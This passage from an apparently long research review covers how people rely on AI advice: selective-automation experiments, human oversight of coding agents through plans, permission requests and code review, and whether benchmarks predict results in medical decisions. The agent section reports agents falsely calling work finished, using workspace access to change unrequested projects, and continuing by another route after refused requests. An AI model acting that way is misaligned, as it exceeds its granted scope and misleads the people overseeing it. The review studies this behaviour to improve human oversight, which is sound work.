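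Straitouri and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). They had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires, in which an AI limited the actions available at each step. People with this support scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and about 2% higher than the AI alone. People and AI together rarely outperform both when the AI is much stronger than the people using it. However, the game had clear rules, and it is unclear whether doctors would accept software that removed options from their screens.

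### Letting the AI decide some cases

Selective automation goes further by letting the AI decide some cases and leaving the rest to a person. Cohen and colleagues used such a rule in their calculation for visual puzzles, and Agarwal and colleagues tested one with people in two stages.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability that each was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against known answers. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the AI alone. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than the AI. The best policy was therefore to automate those statements and leave the ones in between to people.

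In September, a new group of 2,000 people tried five policies, judging up to eight statements under each. The table compares the accuracy the researchers predicted from the first stage with the accuracy they found. The time is the average per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Policy | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
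| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with AI | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation was the most accurate approach, and it cut people's time by more than half. It kept people from overruling the AI when it was more likely to be right than they were. It also avoided some wasted effort, since people worked less carefully when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was completely unsure about.

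People were as accurate when they saw only one of three probabilities, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", as when they saw the exact figure. A designer who has to keep people in charge of every decision may therefore gain little from showing more precise probabilities.

Surprisingly, once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the remaining statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI was close to undecided on those statements, so its probability contained little information. An explanation or a source might have helped more, but the experiment did not include either.

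### Is the person still needed?

Even if an AI should decide all the cases where it is confident, letting it decide the rest too would have lowered accuracy in the 2024 experiment. GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of statements, 1.6 points below the best policy that involved people. The researchers also calculated that an ideal statistical rule for combining people's judgments with the AI's would have been right on 75.3%. People's knowledge could therefore add at most about 2 points to the AI's accuracy, and selective automation achieved most of that gain. Guo and colleagues use a related approach in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025) to measure how much information an AI provides beyond what people's decisions already reflect.

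In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model that could search the web. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, but did not test this.

| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
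| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with AI | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a point. If they decided every case, accuracy would be more than 3 points lower than if the AI decided alone. So the objection is nearly right for recent models on this task.

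The small remaining gain could be an overestimate. The calculation assumes that people do as well when Sol is unsure as they did when GPT-4o was unsure, but the statements that a stronger model is unsure about may also be harder for people. Errors in the answer key add further doubt. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

The result does not carry over easily to hospitals. The participants were amateurs checking facts that the AI could look up, so they had few advantages over it. A doctor may have examined the patient or know something that isn't in the records. If so, she may need to overrule even a very accurate AI in many cases. A hospital could find out by comparing the software's accuracy with that of an ideal rule that also uses the doctor's readings, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

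The most accurate policy may also be unacceptable when some errors are much worse than others. Agarwal and colleagues' rule would automatically classify a statement as true even with a 30% chance that it was false, because people did no better on such statements. A hospital would not send a patient home with a 30% chance of having pneumonia. If missing pneumonia is nine times as harmful as treating it unnecessarily, the software should classify a patient as healthy only when the chance of pneumonia is below 10%. This stricter threshold leaves more cases to the doctor. In some settings, the law or a preference for human responsibility may rule out automation. When the researchers allowed for such a preference, AI advice was worth about 3.5 points in their experiment.

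Selective automation also hides the errors that the AI makes with confidence. In the example with 100 cases, the AI would get 3.5 of the 70 easy ones wrong on average, and nobody would look at them. The hospital would stop learning how accurate the AI is on the cases it decides alone, and an update could make it worse without anyone noticing. Doctors would need to keep reviewing a random sample of these cases. If the AI's accuracy on them fell from 95% to 90%, doctors would have to review about 185 to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test.

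## What changes when the AI writes long outputs or acts for the user?

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Many people now use AI for work that doesn't fit this pattern. A lawyer may ask a chatbot for a ten-page report and revise it with the chatbot over an afternoon. A programmer may hand a whole task to an agent, an AI that uses tools to carry out steps such as running commands and editing files.

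### Partly right answers and long conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues call for better measures of overreliance and name three features of language models that the older measures handle badly: the models produce complex texts, people use them interactively, and they serve almost any purpose.

A long text usually contains both correct and incorrect statements. Suppose the lawyer's report makes 50 statements, of which five are wrong, and she corrects two of those and keeps the rest. A researcher who treats the report as one piece of advice would call this overreliance, because she accepted a wrong report. If the researcher counted statements instead, 94% of her decisions would be appropriate, because she kept the 45 right statements and corrected two of the wrong ones. Neither result reflects how much the three remaining errors matter, and one of them could be in the figure that her client's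 decision depends on.

The all-or-nothing standard also gets harder to meet as texts get longer. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a report with 50 statements has only a 36% chance of being error-free. Almost every long output would count as wrong advice, including many that are worth using.

A person can also rely on only part of an answer, which accept-or-reject measures miss. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who agrees with a model's argument for one option but chooses the other. For writing and coding, they suggest measuring how much of the output a person adopts, for instance by counting words or suggestions. Like the weight of advice, this measures how much the person relied on the AI, but not whether they kept the right parts.

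A judge-advisor trial compares a person's final answer with her first one, but in a conversation with a chatbot, the lawyer may have no first answer. If the chatbot proposed the report's structure in its first reply, she makes every later choice within that structure. By the tenth exchange, it is hard to tell which ideas she would have had alone. Researchers can still compare her with lawyers who work without the chatbot, but this gives an average effect and doesn't show where she should have resisted its suggestions.

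There may be no correct answer to compare career or relationship advice with, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, such as whether the person achieved her goal. On their definition, someone overrelies if she relies on the model and doesn't get the outcome she wanted, and underrelies if she fails without the model when relying on it would have worked.

The first half of this definition would count a person as overreliant for following excellent advice and having bad luck, even if every alternative would have turned out worse. Guo and colleagues' objection to counting every accepted error as overreliance applies here too. The outcome of career advice may also take years to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend adding other measures, such as whether people open sources, ask follow-up questions, feel more confident, or learn less from the task.

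### Five places to check one coding task

Agents make reliance even harder to measure, because users rely on their actions as well as their text. Suppose a clinic's website sends patients every appointment reminder twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. Depending on her settings, she has up to five chances to check the work. The agent first presents a plan. While it works, it asks permission for certain actions. It then shows a diff, which lists the lines it changed. Tests check whether the new code produces the expected results. Finally, the agent writes a summary.

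| | What she can detect | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a needlessly complicated fix | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Permission request | A command that would delete patient records or send them elsewhere | Effects that the wording of the command doesn't reveal |
| List of changes | Edits she didn't ask for, and visible mistakes in the code | Actions that leave no trace in the code, such as opening a file of passwords |
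| Tests | Reminders that still go out twice | Any situation that nobody wrote a test for |
| Final summary | Work that the agent reports as unfinished | Anything that the summary leaves out or gets wrong |

A misunderstanding is easiest to fix when the user catches it in the plan, because there is nothing to undo yet. Misunderstandings are also common. In the preprint *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

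Tests can catch errors that a reader would overlook, but whoever writes them has to know what the code should do. If the agent writes the tests itself, it may repeat its own misunderstanding. For example, it may test that the site sends one reminder per appointment when the clinic wanted one per patient per day, and the incorrect code would pass.

The agent's final summary takes the least effort to read, but it is weak evidence because the agent is reporting on its own work. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) steps in whenever an agent reports a change without showing it.

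Permission requests may be the hardest to judge. If the agent asks to run a clean-up script, the developer has to know what the script does and which database it is connected to. Even a sensible permission can allow too much. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent used that access to change other projects too, which the interviewee had not asked for.

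Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A person who clicks "deny" may object to one command or to everything it was meant to achieve. Salerno and colleagues suggest that interfaces let users say which they mean.

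### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may read plans more closely because plans are in ordinary language and concern what the user wants. But plans may also need changing more often, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for a revision.

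The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show overreliance. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who rejected every dangerous one and approved the rest would approve 99.9% of requests, while a developer who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers need requests they know are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal one. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. This drop resembles the way people stop noticing repeated warnings, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster or less careful from the start.

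Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

The testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but they may still have had some ability to tell them from harmless ones. If they refused harmless commands about as rarely as ordinary users refuse requests, roughly 3% of the time, their d-prime would be about 0.8. In that case, they approved commands so readily that they let most of the dangerous ones through despite that ability.

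Approving actions readily can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile only if $q \times d \times S > k$. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, a check would reveal half of those, and each check takes ten seconds. Checking is then worthwhile only if a dangerous command would do harm equivalent to losing more than 20,000 seconds of work, or about five and a half hours. Overwriting a scratch file would do far less harm than that, and deleting a clinic's records would do far more. Salerno and colleagues accordingly suggest that permission requests show whether an action can be reversed, and that interfaces add a stronger warning or a second confirmation when it can't.

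People without technical training often seem able to tell which actions a task needs when the screen describes them in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and blocked about 60% of the others.

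Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so few went ahead because of the rules alone.

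The experiment doesn't explain why people with rules approved more. They may have felt protected by the rules they had just written. Some of the difference could also come from recruitment, because Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment ended. Some unrequested actions were also welcome. In the group that approved each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might consider helpful.

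### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one, but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

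Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a user who no longer sees permission requests can't object by refusing one. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify these reasons.

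Interrupting also requires the user to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who goes to lunch during such a turn can only check the result afterward.

Developers' own accounts suggest that some of the change comes from paying less attention over time. Salerno and colleagues followed 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with requests over time. While 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 48% said they read requests carefully. But about 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes can do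 less damage.

The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 20 times may want the agent to go ahead in future, or may be tired and working to a deadline. An interface that learned from those clicks could turn a lapse of attention into a permanent rule.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. The measure is loose because it covers seven types of action and counts even a developer who routinely allows web access in a harmless test project. Still, 21% said they often approved reading passwords or other sensitive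 files without close review.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers who inspected lists of changes approved several risky types of action more carefully, but they may have been more cautious in general.

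Anthropic's usage data date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. In August 2026, around the time of Wu and colleagues' survey, the company began making the automated check the default on several plans. Users who keep the new setting see fewer approval requests, so they have to find more of the agent's mistakes in its plan, changes and tests.

### When the code outgrows its reviewers

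At many companies, a second person also checks the work. A developer submits changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they become part of the shared code. A backlog of reviews can build up when agents make code faster to write.

The preprint *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. Developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code. By April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Not all of that increase came from AI use, which raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 in the researchers' main estimate.

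The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over the same period, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

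Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that received a written comment from a person rose by roughly two-thirds even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Even so, the share of pull requests that developers merged into the shared code fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that reverted earlier changes also fell slightly. If weaker review had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, developers would probably have undone more of them. He and colleagues therefore see no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

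These rates are a much weaker measure of how well people checked the code. The merge rate counts changes that passed review, so it could stay high because the changes were good or because reviewers had become less strict. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and undoes the change instead of fixing it, and a security hole or confusing code may go unnoticed for months.

A revert rate can also stay steady even when checking has changed a lot. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them, so 1% of changes go wrong later. If AI cut the share of faulty changes to 1% and reviewers stopped catching any, 1% would still go wrong and the revert rate would be the same. Automated reviewers could also have kept the rate steady by catching faults that people missed.

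Other figures from the company are harder to interpret. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8-fold. The extra fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs, but the researchers lacked the records to tell which. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

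Approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness, since the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say. People were clearly still looking at the pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written. These drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, after the researchers adjusted for author, month and size.

Studies of other projects have found mixed results. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from five agents merged faster on average than those from people, but those from four of the five agents received more comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI in the open-source projects studied closed without an explicit review.

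*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares human review of AI-assisted and other pull requests at 224 organisations. People reviewed the AI-assisted ones less often, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among the heaviest users of agents, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, to below 30%. Even at the earlier date, their work received less review than other people's.

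None of these studies measured what share of the faults reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many there were. A company could measure this by adding known faults to some pull requests and removing them before release, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

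## Do capability benchmarks predict how people decide with AI?

Newer models have replaced most of those used in the experiments so far. The newer models score higher on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model completes without a user. If higher scores reliably led to better decisions, many of the problems found in those experiments would shrink with each new model, and a hospital could choose a chatbot by its exam results. To test whether they do, researchers have given the same tasks to models alone and to people using them.

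### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults in the late summer and autumn of 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

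The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

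| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

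The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models. If a third of the people using the models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

People with a chatbot were no better or worse than the control group at choosing what to do, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of about 5 percentage points.

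The 94.9% figure makes the models look more useful than they were. An answer counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name many conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice of action matters more to a patient, and the models alone got it right in only 56.3% of cases, so someone who always followed their advice would still have chosen wrongly in the other 43.7%.

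### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, users began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, they mentioned more symptoms later. One user with a gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

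In another pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and the chatbot correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as an example of inconsistent advice, but the missing detail, which a doctor would probably have asked about, may explain part of the difference.

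More of the loss occurred after the model gave its advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

A simple formula helps compare the two losses. Let $m$ be the chance that the model names a relevant condition during the conversation, $a$ the chance that the person's final answer is right if it does, and $b$ the chance that her answer is right if it doesn't. Her overall chance of being right is

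$$m\,a + (1-m)\,b.$$

Across the three models, $m$ averaged about 69%. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers were right, so $a$ was at most about 50%, even if nobody found a relevant condition without the model's help. If people had described their symptoms well enough to raise $m$ to 95%, and $a$ had stayed at 50%, about 47% of their answers would have been right, roughly the same as in the control group. If they had instead kept every relevant condition the models named in the actual conversations, at least 69% would have been right.

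Leaving out a symptom is a failure of communication. A person who then follows the resulting bad advice has relied on it too much, but making her more sceptical won't give the chatbot the missing symptom. Better questions from the chatbot might draw it out. Dropping a correct suggestion looks more like underreliance, but it can also be partly a failure of communication, because a person can't simply accept advice that lists several conditions without making clear which is most likely. The experiment can't fully separate underreliance from poor communication, since participants did not record an answer before using the chatbot.

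### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two easier-to-run tests could have predicted these results. For the first, they took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's score on the questions about each condition with the results of people who used that model for the matching scenario.

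The models' exam scores were higher than the scores of people using them in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a model that did well on exam questions about pneumonia was not reliably more helpful to someone with pneumonia symptoms.

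Some of these exam scores are imprecise, which weakens any correlation. The tinnitus score, for example, comes from only six questions. The test also compares results between medical conditions, and with only three models, it can't show whether a model with a higher overall exam score helps people more.

The second test replaced the participants with simulated ones. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, discussed the scenario with one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which was much better than the real participants did.

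The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. When their score for choosing an action was 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people's score was only about 2 to 3 points higher. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship with real people's scores.

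### The same exam questions, with and without a user

The MedQA test compared exam questions with a different task, which may explain some of the mismatch. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed that difference by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. Its dataset contains 7,336 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b about 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Kong and colleagues used part of this dataset in their simulation.

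The main analysis covers 650 participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer. Some answered each question alone before using the chatbot, while others used it from the start. The table shows the second group's accuracy and each model's accuracy when it received the whole question and could write out its reasoning.

| | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
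|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral reasoning | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in maths and physics. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone in those subjects and much better than it in moral reasoning, where people without AI were right more than 70% of the time. Users' knowledge can make up for some of a weak model's errors, but users can also get questions wrong that a strong model would answer correctly alone.

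The average gap between the two models therefore shrank from 25 points without users to 9 points with them, and was only 5 points among people who answered alone first. People still did better with GPT-4o in all five subjects in the table, so the benchmark ranked the models correctly but overstated how much the choice between them mattered to users.

A benchmark score also depends on how researchers run the test. Many leaderboards require the model to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Under that rule, GPT-4o got 74% of the elementary maths questions right, while people using it got 92%. Across subjects and models, single-letter scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Allowing written reasoning reduced the difference to 10 points, so the test format accounted for about half of the original gap.

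Even the better format predicted results on individual questions poorly. The correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and people's accuracy when using it was about 0.45, which accounts for only a fifth of the variation between questions. Chang and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if people's answers had followed the same pattern as the model's.

One study examined more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. People often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the model needed.

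Most of these failures were therefore problems of communication, whereas in the medical study more failures came after the model had named a relevant condition. This may be partly because an exam question has a single right answer, so once the chatbot gives it, the user has less to choose between. The researchers also stopped people from copying and pasting the question, to avoid trivial conversations, so people probably left out details more often than a student who could copy the question from her screen would.

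Conversation sometimes helped as well. Among people who answered alone first, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the chatbot, while 10% of right answers became wrong. On questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong on its own, it gave the right answer in about half of the conversations where the person's final answer was right. The way people asked the question may have helped, although some of these successes could have been luck.

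### Training a simulated user

Chang and colleagues also tried to build a better simulated user. They trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 60% of the questions, then had it discuss the other questions with each chatbot. For each question, they compared the simulated users' accuracy with real people's.

| Correlation with real users' accuracy | GPT-4o as chatbot | Llama as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
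| Chatbot alone, with written reasoning | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated users made too few of the mistakes people make and scored too high, like the simulated patients in the medical study. Training reduced the average error in the predicted accuracy from 19 to 15 points with GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 points with Llama.

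The improvement looks smaller when compared with giving the question straight to the chatbot. That method predicted better than the untrained simulation, and with Llama the trained simulation was barely better than it. A correlation of 0.65 also leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained, though part of this is noise, because some questions had as few as five answers from real people.

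The researchers tested the trained simulation on new questions, but with the same two chatbots and the same kinds of question as in its training data. A company with a new medical chatbot would need a simulation that works for a different model, a different task and perhaps different users, so it would have to check the simulation against real people before trusting it.

### Do better models lead to better work?

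Two models are too few to show how people's results change as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Their tasks included revising reports and analysing data, and experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale.

On tasks involving analysis and writing, people averaged a grade of 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The grades of models working alone rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the strongest model averaged above 6. But people's grades stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used, which was higher than the weak models scored alone and lower than the strong ones did.

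The grades alone don't establish Merali's conclusion that people actively made the strong models' work worse. As in ChatBench, people may have given the model incomplete instructions and so received worse answers to begin with. They had a reason to use a good answer if they got one, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. The experiment also had only a few dozen people per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement in quality.

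Each additional year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%. For a company already satisfied with the quality, that may be reason enough to switch to a newer model. But people were producing written work, and the result may not apply to choosing between two diagnoses.

### Newer models in medicine

Trials with doctors and medical students have produced clearer gains than the study with members of the public. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the others.

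Doctors also gained from a much newer model in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint since extended with tests from 2026. In a randomised experiment, 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. They used conventional resources for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Their plans scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than those of leading models working alone.

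When the doctors used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the advice alone, so the doctors evidently knew things that the AI had missed.

Part of the shortfall may come from how doctors write. The automated grader often marked an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it, and many omissions involved counselling and follow-up. Doctors may think these are too obvious to write down, while chatbots tend to list them.

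Another preprint, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), tested advice from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 scenarios, one doctor per scenario, then saw the AI's recommendations and could revise them. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On cases that would normally go to a specialist, it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Revisions raised the rating for 25.5% of the plans and lowered it for 3.0%.

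The system gave the AI the whole scenario and showed the doctors a finished recommendation, so they did not have to question the AI themselves. This interface removed the first step at which information got lost in the study of the public. It may explain part of the large gain, but the participants, model and task also differed. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who revised their plans without AI, and the researchers used Google's own models to write the scenarios and grade the plans.

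Seven Gemini models, working alone and without web search, scored between 71.6% and 83.1% on a larger set of scenarios built in the same way. The assisted doctors therefore probably still did worse than the AI, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, though the comparison is rough because the scenarios were not the same.

Better treatment plans may not improve patients' health. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a trial in real primary care in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. Patients may recover despite a poor plan or fail to follow a good one, so a study would need many patients to detect a small benefit.

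There is considerable need for newer trials involving the public. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. It also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, which underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of problems treatable at home. Because the test used prepared case descriptions, it measured how often the product's advice was wrong but not how many patients would follow it.

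### What a designer can learn from a benchmark score

A benchmark is most informative when the AI will work under similar conditions. If a hospital's software receives the whole image and decides some cases by itself, its accuracy on similar images directly estimates how well it will do. But when patients have to describe their symptoms to a chatbot, the benchmark score measures how well the model does with a complete description, which many patients won't provide.

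A large difference in scores is still some reason to expect people to do better with the higher-scoring model, as they did in ChatBench. But a designer can't assume that a 25-point gain on the benchmark will raise users' accuracy by close to 25 points. By the formula above, raising $m$ by 10 points raises people's accuracy by $10 \times (a - b)$ points. If people use half of the right answers they receive and never find one themselves, the gain is 5 points. If they use 90% of the right answers but would have been right 70% of the time anyway, the gain is 2 points. When the gain is that small, a cheaper or faster model may be the better choice.

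The benchmark score also can't show whether a chatbot is better than what people already use. A designer would need a comparison group to find that out. In the medical study, people without a chatbot mostly used a search engine, and they named relevant conditions more often than people using models that could pass the exam questions.

She would also need to record whether the right answer appeared in each conversation and whether the user kept it. If it rarely appears, the chatbot may need to ask more questions or get information from the patient's records. If it often appears but users don't keep it, a more capable model may not help much until the interface makes the answer easier to recognise.

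## Why do studies of decision interfaces lag behind capability benchmarks?

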